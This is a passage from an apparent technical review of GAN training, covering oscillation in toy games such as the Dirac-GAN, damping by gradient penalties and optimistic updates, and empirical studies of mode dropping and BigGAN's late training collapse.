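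The good images didn't come from an equilibrium, since the discriminator could still gain by changing alone. To explain why joint training might still favour good generators, Schäfer and colleagues hypothesised that a discriminator takes longer to learn flaws that are hard to see, and that joint training is most stable when the discriminator improves slowly. In support, they stopped GANs at different stages of training on CIFAR-10 and trained a new discriminator against each frozen generator. All the discriminators became nearly perfect, but they took longer when the generator had a higher Inception score. This is a correlation, and they left a thorough test of the hypothesis to others.

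They expected competitive gradient descent to strengthen the effect, and compared it with Adam on CIFAR-10 using several losses and penalties. Competitive gradient descent achieved the best Inception score with the Wasserstein loss and no limit on the critic's slope. The score was about 10% higher than that of a standard Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty trained with Adam. This result is the paper's strongest evidence, because without a limit on slope the critic's payoff has no maximum whenever the generated and real distributions differ. The generator therefore cannot have learned by minimising its loss against an optimal critic. With the original GAN loss and little or no regularization, competitive gradient descent became erratic, though it still did better than Adam.

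Competitive gradient descent adds explicit anticipation, so the experiment does not show that ordinary joint training has the same benefit. The Inception score is also a poor test for mode collapse, because a generator can score well with little variety within each class. Schäfer and colleagues' argument implies that unrolling more steps should eventually do harm, as the simulated discriminator learns to pick out individual training examples. Metz and colleagues used at most 20 steps, which is probably too few to test this. Ten steps were worse than five for the smaller networks on coloured digits, but better on Stacked MNIST and CIFAR-10.

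### Look-ahead in recent GANs

Unrolling still appears in small projects. *Unrolled Creative Adversarial Network For Generating Novel Musical Pieces* (2025) used a single unrolling step in a music generator and reported more varied output after 20 passes through the data.

The leading image GANs of 2025 and 2026 have taken other approaches. In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) trained a generator with 602 million parameters on ImageNet. It reached an FID of 2.18 at 256 × 256 resolution, a record for generating such images in a single step. They combined gradient penalties with a relativistic loss, which compares the scores of real and generated images directly, and used no unrolling or other look-ahead.

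They also reduced the learning rate in proportion to the networks' width, because the same learning rate changes the outputs of a wider network more at each step. Without this adjustment, their second-smallest model had an FID of 56.7 instead of 15.6 on a test with 5,000 images. With smaller steps, the generator also moves less before the discriminator responds, and using them takes much less computation than simulating that response.

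In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025), a GAN trained with a relativistic loss and two gradient penalties covered all 1,000 combinations in Stacked MNIST. With the same penalties and the original loss, it covered 693. In *UCD*, Xia, Xue and colleagues (2025) reported that GAN training still suffers from mode collapse and rarely converges properly. They withhold the class label from the discriminator so that it has to learn more from the image itself. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) instead adds a loss that keeps the generator's outputs consistent across resolutions.

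## Can GAN training circle without losing diversity?

GAN training can circle around the solution forever while the generator keeps all its diversity, so oscillation has a cause separate from the loss of diversity. The simplest model of this oscillation is a game in which one player chooses a number x to minimise the product xy and the other chooses a number y to maximise it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0.

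### Two players and the product xy

The gradient of xy is y for the first player and x for the second. With a step size of η, simultaneous updates are

x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx.

Each step is at right angles to the line between the players' position and the solution, so it takes them slightly further away. For example, a step of size 0.1 from (1, 0) leads to (1, 0.1). This is why the squared distance grows by the factor of 1 + η² per step mentioned earlier. With a step size of 0.1, the squared distance grows by only 1% per step, but over 1,000 steps the distance itself grows about 145-fold.

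With alternating updates, the second player responds to the new value of x. The quantity x² + y² − ηxy then stays constant, so the players stay on an ellipse if η is below 2. Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, they complete a lap about every 63 steps, and their distance from the solution stays between 0.98 and 1.03. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) proved that simultaneous updates diverge in this game and that alternating ones stay bounded without converging. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) showed the same bounded cycling in zero-sum games more generally.

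With infinitely small steps, the players would follow an exact circle whether they update in turn or simultaneously, so taking turns doesn't cause the circling. With finite steps, alternating updates stay close to that circle, while simultaneous updates drift outwards.

The average position over T alternating steps approaches the solution, with an error proportional to 1/T. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) proves the same rate for games in which the players choose probabilities, if some equilibrium gives every option a positive probability. The known guarantee for simultaneous steps in such games is only 1/√T. As with fictitious play, these guarantees cover only the average.

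### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same circling in a tiny GAN, which they called the Dirac-GAN. All of the data sit at the point 0 on a line. The generator always outputs the single number θ, whatever the noise. The discriminator has one parameter, ψ, and the logit of its score at x is ψx, so ψ is the slope of the logit. With the original loss, the value of the game is

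V = −log 2 − log(1 + exp(ψθ)).

(The paper gives the logit the opposite sign, which makes no difference to the results.) Taking the gradients and letting the steps become infinitely small, we get the rates of change

dθ/dt = σψ and dψ/dt = −σθ,

where σ is the discriminator's score at θ. The generator moves in the direction in which the score rises, and the discriminator tilts its slope towards the data. Both rates contain the same factor σ, so the changes in θ² and ψ² cancel exactly. The sum θ² + ψ² stays constant, and the pair moves around a circle.

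Near the solution, σ is about 1/2, so the equations are approximately linear. The matrix of their coefficients, the Jacobian, has rows (0, 1/2) and (−1/2, 0). Its eigenvalues λ satisfy λ² = −1/4, so they are i/2 and −i/2. The real part of an eigenvalue determines whether a disturbance grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part determines how fast it rotates. Here the real parts are zero, so the system circles the solution without approaching it or moving away. Combining the two equations gives d²θ/dt² = −θ/4, the equation for a weight on a frictionless spring. One lap takes about 12.6 units of time.

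Suppose the generator starts to the right of the data. The discriminator learns a negative slope, which pushes the generator left. The slope keeps getting steeper until the generator reaches 0, so the push is strongest where it should be zero, and the generator overshoots. Training doesn't flatten the slope at that moment, because when the real and generated points are both at 0, the discriminator's score there is 1/2 for any slope ψ.

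Mescheder and colleagues proved that simultaneous steps increase the distance from the solution at every learning rate, and observed stable cycles with alternating steps. Extra discriminator steps before each generator step don't remove the imaginary eigenvalues, and a faster discriminator didn't help in their tests either. Unless θ is 0, the discriminator has no optimal ψ to reach, because a steeper slope always separates the two points better. With the non-saturating loss, the continuous version converges, but extremely slowly. The distance takes roughly 60 laps to shrink from 1 to 0.1, and roughly 6,000 to reach 0.01.

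The generator and the data in this example are both point masses throughout, so the circling has nothing to do with lost variety. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) introduced the shifted-Gaussian example that Yang and colleagues later adapted, in which the generator keeps full variety throughout. Its outputs always form a cloud of the right size and shape, and only the cloud's position can be wrong. The payoff is the game xy in two dimensions, with the solution moved to the centre of the data. In the 2017 simulations, gradient training circled that point at every step size.

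In both examples, as in the delta-function argument, each network follows a gradient that treats the other as fixed. But this generator is designed so that it cannot collapse, so it can only move from place to place as it follows the critic's slope.

### A gradient penalty acts as friction

A weight on a spring comes to rest if there is friction, and a penalty on the discriminator's slope has the same effect. The R1 penalty is γ/2 times the average squared slope at real data points, where γ sets its strength. R2 is the same penalty at generated points. Both are zero-centred, meaning that they push the slope towards zero. In the Dirac-GAN, each of them equals γψ²/2. This adds −γψ to the discriminator's rate of change, and the eigenvalues become

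λ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1/4).

Both eigenvalues now have a negative real part for any positive γ, so training converges if it starts near the solution and the learning rate is small enough. The path spirals inwards when γ is below 1 and stops rotating when γ is 1 or more. Increasing γ too far slows convergence. The distance to the solution eventually shrinks at a rate of 0.05 when γ is 0.1, 0.5 when γ is 1, and only 0.025 when γ is 10, because the discriminator then hardly moves and the generator receives only a small gradient.

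Mescheder and colleagues extended the analysis to general GANs and classified training methods by whether they converge when started close to the solution. Convergence depends on whether the real and generated data fill the space or lie on thin surfaces within it. Natural images probably resemble the second case, since almost every random arrangement of pixels is noise.

| Method | Data fill the space | Data may lie on thin surfaces |
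|---|---|---|
| Original GAN, no penalty | converges | may not converge |
| Wasserstein GAN | may not converge | may not converge |
| WGAN-GP, which pushes the critic's slope towards 1 | may not converge | may not converge |
| DRAGAN, another penalty that is not zero-centred | converges | may not converge |
| Instance noise, added to real and generated data | converges | converges |
| Consensus optimization, which penalises large gradients in both networks | converges | converges |
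| R1, R2 and related zero-centred penalties | converges | converges |

The negative results for Wasserstein GANs assume a fixed number of critic steps per generator step. A Wasserstein GAN converges if the critic trains to completion before each generator step. WGAN-GP also works well on images, although the table lists it as non-convergent. Mescheder and colleagues left the explanation for this to future work.

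Their proof for R1 and R2 assumes that the generator can match the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any small deviation. In experiments on ImageNet and on portraits at 1024 × 1024 pixels, training without a penalty soon led to mode collapse, while training with R1 was stable. R1 was a remedy for oscillation but also prevented a loss of diversity, so the two faults may be connected in large networks even though they are separate in the Dirac-GAN.

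### Friction from the data

Why does the original GAN converge without a penalty when the data fill the space? Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, proved this for small simultaneous steps. Their theorem applies close to an equilibrium under four assumptions:

- The generator reproduces the data exactly, and the discriminator scores all real data at 1/2. (They also gave a version for generators that can't match the data, but it requires a discriminator that is linear in its parameters.)
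- The loss is curved where the score is 1/2. The Wasserstein loss is a straight line, so it doesn't qualify.
- Any small change to either network either has a measurable effect or leads to another equilibrium.
- Generators near the equilibrium produce outputs in exactly the same region as the data.

The original GAN loss damps the oscillation by flattening the discriminator's slope. If the discriminator still has a slope after the generator has matched the data, it will be confidently right about some examples and confidently wrong about just as many. A confident mistake raises the original loss by more than a confident correct answer lowers it, so reducing the loss flattens the slope. With the Wasserstein loss, the two effects cancel, so the critic's slope stays the same.

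To see how damping depends on the data, we can modify the Dirac-GAN so that the data have standard deviation s around 0 and the generator's samples have the same spread around θ. Near the solution, the equations are then the same as those of the original Dirac-GAN with a gradient penalty of strength s²/2. With s = 1, the distance from the solution halves in less than a quarter of a lap. With s = 0.1, halving takes about 22 laps, and with s = 0 there is no damping. Data on a thin surface vary along the surface but not at right angles to it, so damping is missing in the perpendicular directions, and R1 and R2 supply it there.

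Nagarajan and Kolter also found circling in a generator's spread instead of its position. Their setting is much like Yang's example with uniform data, except that the discriminator uses x². With the Wasserstein loss, the outputs alternate between too spread out and too concentrated, but these swings die out with the original loss.

Friction can also come from the generator's side. Nagarajan and Kolter proposed adding the squared size of the discriminator's gradient to the generator's loss. That gradient is large when the discriminator is about to change, so the penalty takes some account of the discriminator's next move, much as a single unrolling step does. On the ring of eight Gaussians used by Metz and colleagues, the penalty quickly spread the generator's outputs over the clusters. A more recent method, from *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026), penalises the generator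 for moving away from a running average of its own past weights. The paper proves that in the Dirac-GAN, any positive weight on this penalty gives all the eigenvalues negative real parts.

These theorems apply only near a solution. Flokas and colleagues proved a result for more distant starting points, in games where each player's parameters are inputs to functions and the payoff is convex-concave in the functions' outputs. Continuous gradient training converges to the solution of this "hidden" game between outputs if the payoff is strictly curved for at least one player, as the original GAN loss is for the discriminator, and the solution can be reached from the starting point. If the hidden game resembles xy, training can cycle, but adding a small penalty makes it converge to a slightly different solution. The proof requires each output to have its own parameters, whereas a neural network's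 weights affect all of its outputs.

### Optimistic and extragradient updates

Another approach keeps the loss and changes the update rule. The extragradient method, which dates from 1976, first takes a trial step, computes the gradients at the new position, and then applies them from the original position. In the game xy, the first player's update becomes

x ← x − η(y + ηx).

The extra term, −η²x, pulls x towards 0, and the matching term, −η²y, does the same for y. Each update then multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 − η² + η⁴ instead of 1 + η², but requires two gradient computations.

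Optimistic updates, which Daskalakis and colleagues proposed for GANs, need only one. They assume that the gradient will keep changing as it did in the last step. If g is the current gradient and g′ the previous one, the update is

x ← x − ηg − η(g − g′).

In the game xy, the change in x's gradient is the other player's last move, so the added term is again about −η²x. Gidel and colleagues derived the same rule from the extragradient method by reusing the gradient from the previous trial step. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that in games of this form the players' final position converges, not just their average position. In *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (2022), de Montbrun and Renault found the exact limit on the step size, which for xy is 1/√3 (about 0.58).

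*Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025) shows that even the plain gradient rule can converge. In the game xy, one simultaneous step with step sizes α and β multiplies the area of any region of starting points by 1 + αβ, so the region can never shrink to a point if both step sizes are always zero or positive. Shugart and Altschuler instead have one player step backwards while the other steps forwards, and then swap. With steps of size h, the two moves together multiply both x and y by 1 − h². They proved that a modified schedule converges for general convex-concave games, but games between neural networks are rarely convex-concave.

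The table compares the rules in a constructed example where both players start at (1, 0). The total length of training (step size times number of steps) is the same in both columns.

| Update rule | Distance after 1,000 steps of size 0.1 | Distance after 10,000 steps of size 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 145 | 1.65 |
| Alternating | between 0.98 and 1.03 | about 1.00 |
| Extragradient | 0.0069 | 0.61 |
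| Optimistic | 0.0063 | 0.61 |
| Backward and forward steps | 0.0066 | 0.61 |

Smaller steps reduce the outward drift of simultaneous updates, but they also weaken some remedies. Yang and colleagues pointed out this drawback of optimistic updates, whose correction is proportional to the square of the step size. In their version of the shifted Gaussian, the oscillation faded very slowly at small learning rates. They removed it by giving the discriminator information about the generator's whole distribution, so it could adjust its scores as soon as the generator crossed the correct position. A gradient penalty doesn't have this drawback, because its damping per unit of training time doesn't depend on the step size.

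A second difficulty appears when the players interact much more weakly in some directions of the game than in others. The strongest interaction limits the step size, and the weakest then determines the overall speed. With optimistic updates and a step size of 0.5, de Montbrun and Renault's formula gives a halving of the distance about every 2 steps in a direction with interaction strength 1, but only about every 550 steps in a direction with strength 0.1.

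These methods have also improved GANs trained on simulated DNA sequences and images, but the gains are modest compared with the difference between spiralling out and converging in the toy game. Daskalakis and colleagues trained Wasserstein GANs on simulated DNA sequences, where they knew the true distribution. Optimistic updates consistently achieved a smaller KL divergence from it than variants of gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, they reported a better Inception score when they added optimism to the Adam optimiser than with Adam alone. Gidel and colleagues improved the Inception score and FID on the same dataset by 4 to 6% over an earlier GAN. However, optimistic updates were among the methods that eventually diverged in the two-cluster experiment described earlier.

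### When there is no equilibrium to reach

Friction can bring training to rest only if there is a suitable resting point. The local theorems mostly assume that the generator can match the data exactly. Farnia and Ozdaglar studied a case where it can't, because the data follow a Gaussian distribution wider than any the generator can produce. They proved that the original GAN then has no equilibrium, and neither do several Wasserstein versions.

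In one constructed one-dimensional case, no generator is a best response to its own optimal discriminator. The data has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the generator can produce a Gaussian with any mean but a standard deviation of at most 1. If the generator has some spread, its distribution is still too narrow, so the logit of the optimal discriminator is a parabola that opens upwards, as in the earlier Gaussian example that started from s = 0.5. The generator can then always increase its score by moving its mean further from the bottom of the parabola. If the generator produces a point mass, the optimal discriminator rejects that one point, so the generator gains by moving.

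The problem doesn't arise when the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce, because the parabola then opens downwards and holds the generator in place. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that the Wasserstein versions have an equilibrium in this case.

They also tested whether trained GANs end at an equilibrium, where changing the generator alone could not lower its loss. They trained three types of GAN on handwritten digits and on faces for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and kept training the generator. In all six experiments, the generator's loss fell rapidly and the images got worse. This resembles the earlier examples in which a generator follows an outdated discriminator too far, but the experiment measured image quality, not whether the outputs converged to a single image.

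Farnia and Ozdaglar proposed a weaker solution concept, the proximal equilibrium, which allows the discriminator a limited response before one judges whether the generator has gained. They replaced V(G,D) with

the maximum over D′ of V(G,D′) − (λ/2)‖D′ − D‖²,

and looked for an equilibrium of this new game. Here D′ is the discriminator after its response, and the last term penalises the average squared difference between the slopes of D′ and D at real data points. A very large λ prevents any response, which gives the ordinary equilibrium. At λ = 0 the response is unlimited, and the solutions are those of the minimax problem. For Wasserstein GANs, they proved under certain conditions that the generator closest to the data is part of a proximal equilibrium, even in cases where no ordinary equilibrium exists.

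When they repeated the frozen-discriminator experiment with λ = 0.1, the loss barely changed and the images kept their quality. They then trained with the new objective, giving the discriminator 20 extra optimisation steps before each generator step. On CIFAR-10, the Inception score rose from 4.16 to 4.56 for a Wasserstein GAN with clipped weights, and from 2.52 to 4.23 for a wider version. As with unrolling, part of the gain may come from a more up-to-date discriminator.

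### Stable training with missing modes

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) extends the local convergence proof for R1 and R2 to the relativistic loss. It also shows that local convergence does not guarantee stable training from scratch. R1 alone is enough for local convergence in theory, but on Stacked MNIST, training with R1 alone diverged early with both the original and the relativistic loss. Varying the penalty's strength between 0.1 and 100 did not stabilise the relativistic version. The discriminator's slopes exploded at generated images, probably because these images start far from the real data, where R1 has little influence.

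Adding R2, which directly penalises the slopes at generated images, made training stable with both losses. But in this setting the GAN with the original loss missed almost a third of the digit combinations, so a GAN can lose diversity even when its training no longer oscillates.

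## How much do trained image GANs leave out?

Goodfellow wrote in 2016 that complete collapse was rare and partial collapse common. He illustrated the problem with a generator that produced one cluster at a time from a ring of Gaussians. Photographs have no such visible clusters, so researchers had to measure indirectly what a generator leaves out. Most of their tests are run after training has finished, so they can show that something is missing, but not whether the generator produced it earlier.

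The delta-function argument most directly predicts that a generator will cycle between kinds of output. By itself, it doesn't explain why a generator would leave out the same kinds throughout training, or why training would suddenly break down after a long stable period.

### Estimating variety from duplicates

In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs and each pair could match. Arora and Zhang (2017) used this "birthday paradox" in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* to estimate how many different images a generator makes. Arora, Risteski and Zhang later presented the test again at ICLR in *Do GANs learn the distribution?*

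Suppose that a generator makes N different images equally often. A batch of s images contains about s²/2 pairs, each of which matches with probability 1/N, so the probability of no duplicate is about

exp(−s²/2N).

The probability that a batch of s images contains a duplicate is one half when N, the number of different images the generator makes, is s²/(2 log 2), or about 0.72s². If half of all batches of 400 contain a duplicate, N is about 115,000. Arora and Zhang used the simpler estimate N = s², which gives 160,000.

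A GAN's outputs vary continuously, so two of them are almost never identical in every pixel. The test therefore looks for near-duplicates:

1. Draw a batch of s images from the generator.
2. Let a computer pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Have a person judge whether any of these pairs are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches to see how often duplicates occur.

Arora and Zhang trained a DCGAN on CelebA, which contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. At least half of the batches of 400 generated faces contained a duplicate, as did 90% of the batches of 640. By the formula above, the second result implies about 89,000 different faces, which roughly agrees with the estimate from the first. Both estimates are smaller than the training set. The training images closest to the duplicates looked different from them, so the generator had not simply memorised photographs. ALI,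 a GAN that also trains a network to turn images back into noise, needed batches of 1,000 for half of them to contain a duplicate, which implies about 720,000 different faces.

Variety can also differ greatly between classes within a single generator. In a Stacked GAN trained on CIFAR-10 with class labels, duplicates became likely in batches of 50 for cars and frogs, but not until 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships. This implies a hundredfold difference in the estimated number of distinct images.

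The estimate assumes that a generator makes all its images equally often. If it makes one image 10% of the time and never repeats any other, a batch of 20 has a 61% chance of containing a duplicate, even though the number of possible images is unlimited. Arora and Zhang accepted this limitation because making some images far more often than others would itself be a fault. They found this fault in a DCGAN trained on bedrooms, where about 5% of the images had the same pattern of noise, while even the most similar clean images did not look alike. The test also works poorly on blurry images, so they could not use it for a comparison with variational autoencoders, an older type of generative model.

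A generator that produces around 100,000 different faces has less variety than real people do, but it is far from a point mass. The test also uses a single snapshot of the generator, so it can't show whether the generator moves between modes. When Arora and Zhang trained DCGANs with larger discriminators, the estimated number of faces grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. The delta-function argument doesn't predict this relationship, because it concerns how far the generator moves between discriminator updates, not how much the discriminator can represent.

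### Objects missing from scenes

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for objects missing from the images generated by GANs trained on churches and bedrooms, which a count of duplicates can't identify. They used a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 classes such as "bed" or "person", and compared the average area of each class in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images.

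A Progressive GAN trained on churches produced too few people, cars and fences, and one trained on bedrooms produced too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps. To compare models, Bau and colleagues applied the FID formula to the pixel counts. The resulting distance is zero if the counts have the same averages and covariances in real and generated images. On bedrooms, it was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. StyleGAN made beds, curtains and cushions about as often as they appear in the data, but it made too few doors, wardrobes and people.

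A generator that produces an object too rarely might still be able to produce it. To check this, Bau and colleagues took real photographs containing such an object and searched for the closest image the generator could make. Searching through noise vectors quickly gets stuck in a deep generator, so they searched instead for an input to its later layers. These layers can make every image that the whole generator can, and possibly more, so if they can't produce an object from any input, the whole generator can't either.

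In the resulting reconstructions, the generator left out large human figures and the parallel lines of fences entirely, rather than drawing them badly. The search is not exhaustive, so it might miss an input that would reproduce a photograph. However, it reconstructed the generator's own images almost perfectly, which suggests that most of the failures on photographs came from the generator.

These results show that finished generators leave things out, and the pattern of omissions makes cycling an unlikely cause. If a generator had dropped people as part of a cycle, their absence at the end would depend on when training stopped. But people were too rare in generated images of both churches and bedrooms, and with both StyleGAN and Progressive GAN. Bau and colleagues concluded that generators skip subjects that are hard to draw while keeping average image quality high.

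### Training classifiers on generated images

If generated images had the same distribution as real ones, a classifier trained on them would classify real photographs as well as one trained on real photographs. Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry (2017) tested this in *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions*, using CelebA faces at 64 × 64 pixels. They trained one GAN on smiling faces and another on the rest, then trained a simple linear classifier to tell the two sets of generated faces apart. With DCGANs, the classifier labelled 77.1% of real faces correctly, compared with 85.6% for one trained on the original 156,160 photographs. A classifier trained on a random selection of about 150 of those photographs reached 76.2%.

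Poor image quality is unlikely to explain the lower accuracy, because a separate classifier trained on real photographs agreed with the intended label for 96.1% of the DCGANs' faces. Generating ten times as many faces did not improve the result. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that the GANs reproduced typical faces but lost variety towards the edges of the distribution, which they called boundary distortion. Counting modes would not detect this loss, because it occurs within a mode.

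Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, applied the idea to ImageNet. They replaced every training photograph with a generated image of the same class, trained a standard classifier on the result, and tested it on real photographs. One set of images came from BigGAN-deep, a version of the GAN introduced by Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. Another came from VQ-VAE-2, which trains without a discriminator by maximising a bound on the probability of the data. At 256 × 256 pixels, the results were:

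| Source of training images | Accuracy on real photographs | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.1% | 2.5 |
| BigGAN-deep | 42.7% | 11.8 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 54.8% | 38.1 |

BigGAN-deep has a much better FID than VQ-VAE-2, but its images are worse for training a classifier. BigGAN-deep takes the class label as an input and was given every label, so any loss of variety had to occur within classes. The classifier trained on its images did not recognise any real photographs from four classes (balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula). The one trained on VQ-VAE-2's images recognised at least one photograph from every class.

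Ravuri and Vinyals tested how much of the difference comes from lost variety by adjusting truncation, which redraws any noise values too far from zero. Truncation makes the images clearer but more alike. At the strongest setting, BigGAN-deep had an Inception score of 339, higher than the real photographs' 332, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 5.1%. At the setting with the best accuracy, the Inception score was only 109. A GAN can therefore score better than real data on a common measure of quality while missing most of the variety within each class.

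Truncation happens after training, so this loss of variety is deliberate and isn't evidence of mode collapse. With little truncation, accuracy was still 30 percentage points below that of real photographs, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that gap comes from missing variety and how much from flaws in the images. GANs don't always do worse on this test. On CIFAR-10, BigGAN reached 71.9%, compared with 64.0% for PixelCNN, which trains by maximising the probability of the data.

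### Precision, recall and coverage

FID can miss a dropped mode because it compares only the averages and covariances of image features. In a constructed example, the data form eight equal clusters evenly spaced around a circle, and the generator reproduces every second cluster perfectly but omits the rest. Both distributions have the same average and covariance, so the Fréchet distance is zero even though half of the data is missing. Such an exact match is unlikely with image features, which have far more dimensions, but FID is a single number and still cannot distinguish missing modes from poor images.

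Precision and recall measure realism and coverage separately. Precision is the share of generated images that look real, and recall is the share of the real distribution that the generator covers. In the example with eight clusters, an ideal measurement would give a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2.

To estimate precision, a computer uses an image classifier to convert every image into a list of features. It then draws a sphere around each real image, just large enough to reach the third-nearest other real image. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one sphere. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside spheres drawn the same way around the generated images. A few stray generated images can inflate recall, because isolated images have large spheres. Coverage avoids this problem by keeping the spheres around the real images and counting how many contain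 a generated image.

*One Pass Is Not Enough* reports measurements from 2026 for several published models. On CIFAR-10, these include:

| Model | Type | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 0.674 | 0.467 | 1.86 |
| EDM | Diffusion | 0.675 | 0.618 | 1.96 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 0.619 | 0.567 | 11.18 |
| Mean Flows, one step | Flow matching | 0.687 | 0.586 | 2.87 |
| Consistency model trained from scratch, one step | Consistency | 0.702 | 0.419 | 8.79 |

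Diffusion models generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. EDM, a diffusion model from 2022, has almost the same precision and FID as StyleGAN-XL, a GAN from the same year, but the GAN's recall is much lower. Comparing the two by FID alone would miss this difference.

Even a second sample of real photographs would usually have a recall below 1, so a recall of 0.467 does not mean that 53% of the photographs are missing. GANs don't always have the lowest recall. On CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality face images, the GAN StyleSwin had a recall of 0.362, while the diffusion models RDM and DDPM had 0.495 and 0.147.

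The same paper proposes a new mapping network, the part of a StyleGAN generator that first processes the noise. In StyleGAN2-ADA, trained on animal faces, the replacement raised recall from 0.507 to 0.565, with the loss and training schedule unchanged. The design of the generator may therefore account for part of the gap. But coverage stayed almost the same, at 0.835 before and 0.833 after, and on CIFAR-10 recall fell slightly, from 0.685 to 0.669. (These StyleGAN2-ADA figures come from different evaluation software and are not comparable with the table.)

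The comparison could be biased toward the paper's own main method, which pairs every training image with a nearby generated one and has the highest precision and recall in the paper's tests. The figures also all come from finished models, so low recall could reflect either a lasting gap or one stage of a cycle.

### BigGAN's late collapse

Brock and colleagues observed a failure that develops differently. They enlarged an earlier GAN and trained it on ImageNet in bigger batches, which greatly improved its images. But after improving for a long time, the images went from their best quality to their worst within a few hundred steps. They therefore reported scores from copies of the networks saved just before the collapse.

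Training collapsed sooner with larger batches and wider layers. With batches of up to 1,024 images, it ran for a million steps without collapsing. With batches of 2,048, it collapsed after 732,000 steps, or after about 295,000 when the layers were also 50% wider. With all of the improvements, it collapsed after about 165,000 steps, by which time the FID had reached 8.5, compared with 18.7 for the earlier GAN.

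To find a warning sign of collapse, they monitored the networks' weights, gradients and losses. The largest singular values of each weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix can stretch its input, were the most informative. In a few generator layers, usually including the first, the largest value grew throughout training and exploded at the collapse. Limiting these values prevented the explosion but not the collapse, so the explosion was probably a symptom.

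The discriminator's loss approached zero during training and jumped at the collapse. Before the collapse, the discriminator had memorised its training set. It correctly classified more than 98% of the training photographs as real, but only 50 to 55% of photographs it had not seen.

Brock and colleagues then restarted training from copies saved 10,000 or 20,000 steps before a collapse, changing one thing each time:

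| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Freeze the generator | The discriminator stays stable and its loss falls slowly |
| Freeze the discriminator | The generator collapses immediately |
| Lower the discriminator's learning rate | Immediate collapse |
| Lower the generator's learning rate | Later collapse, in some cases by over 100,000 steps, but no further improvement |
| Take more discriminator steps per generator step | No effect, or a delay at the same cost |

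When they froze the discriminator, its loss rose above 300, from a normal range of 0 to 3. This agrees with Farnia and Ozdaglar's frozen-discriminator experiments, which were much smaller in scale. Neither result shows whether the outputs converged to a single image.

In the ordinary runs, the discriminator took two steps for each generator step, and training still collapsed. The delta-function argument can help explain why the damage spreads so fast once the discriminator falls behind, but not why it falls behind after 165,000 successful steps. The amount of data may matter, since BigGAN remained stable for hundreds of thousands of steps on 292 million photographs, more than 200 times as many as in the ImageNet training set. On ImageNet, a strong R1 penalty prevented the collapse but lowered the Inception score by 45%.

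Some BigGAN models had a separate fault that looks more like a point mass. For certain classes, the generator made only one or two distinct images, while its other classes remained varied. The numbers representing the affected classes inside the generator had grown very large. Brock and colleagues did not report any cycling between these images, and none of their final models appeared to have the fault.

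### Do image GANs cycle during training?

Detecting cycling requires examining the generator repeatedly during training. Santurkar and colleagues did this with small GANs trained on subsets of CelebA and of LSUN, a collection of scenes, chosen so that all classes were equally common. They used a separate classifier to sort images generated at different stages of training into classes. A perfect generator would make each class equally often at every stage.

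Every GAN they tested generated some classes too often, and the imbalance persisted throughout training. They wrote that the dominant classes "often fluctuate wildly". In the Wasserstein GAN and the GAN from Salimans and colleagues, different classes dominated at different times, as one would expect from the delta-function argument. In BEGAN, a GAN whose discriminator is an autoencoder, the same classes dominated from beginning to end.

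This is the most direct evidence of cycling on photographs among these studies, but the images were only 64 × 64 pixels, and one of the LSUN tests had just three classes. The fluctuating class shares don't establish that the discriminator was driving the generator from one class to the next, since random variation between batches could also make the shares drift. Different GANs also tended to favour the same classes, which suggests that some classes were easier to learn.

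Averaging a generator's weights over time improves results, which is indirect evidence that the weights oscillate around a better solution. Yazıcı and colleagues found on a grid of Gaussians that averaging helped even when training already used optimistic updates or a zero-centred gradient penalty, and inferred that these methods had not fully stopped the cycling. But averaging also smooths out random noise, so it could help even without cycling. When Yazıcı and colleagues gave the averaged and ordinary image generators the same noise vectors, the two made similar images, which fits small movements around one solution better than jumps between distant modes.

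There is little evidence that large image GANs cycle. Durr and colleagues treated switching from mode to mode as a key symptom of mode collapse, but their simulation used points in a plane. The statistics that Brock and colleagues monitored cannot show whether particular kinds of image came and went. They also evaluated BigGAN with averaged weights, as is now common. Their average covered roughly the last 10,000 steps, so faster oscillations could have occurred without affecting the published scores.

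A more direct test would follow an unaveraged generator during training and record how often it makes each kind of image and how the discriminator scores that kind. If the delta-function argument is right, the score for a dominant kind of image should fall first, and the generator should then move to whatever scores higher.

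## What else could make a GAN drop modes?

Trained image GANs often leave out the same things every time, such as people in images of churches and bedrooms. A generator that always moves toward the discriminator's highest current score should leave out different things at different times. Researchers have proposed several other causes of missing modes, and some of these would make the same modes stay missing.

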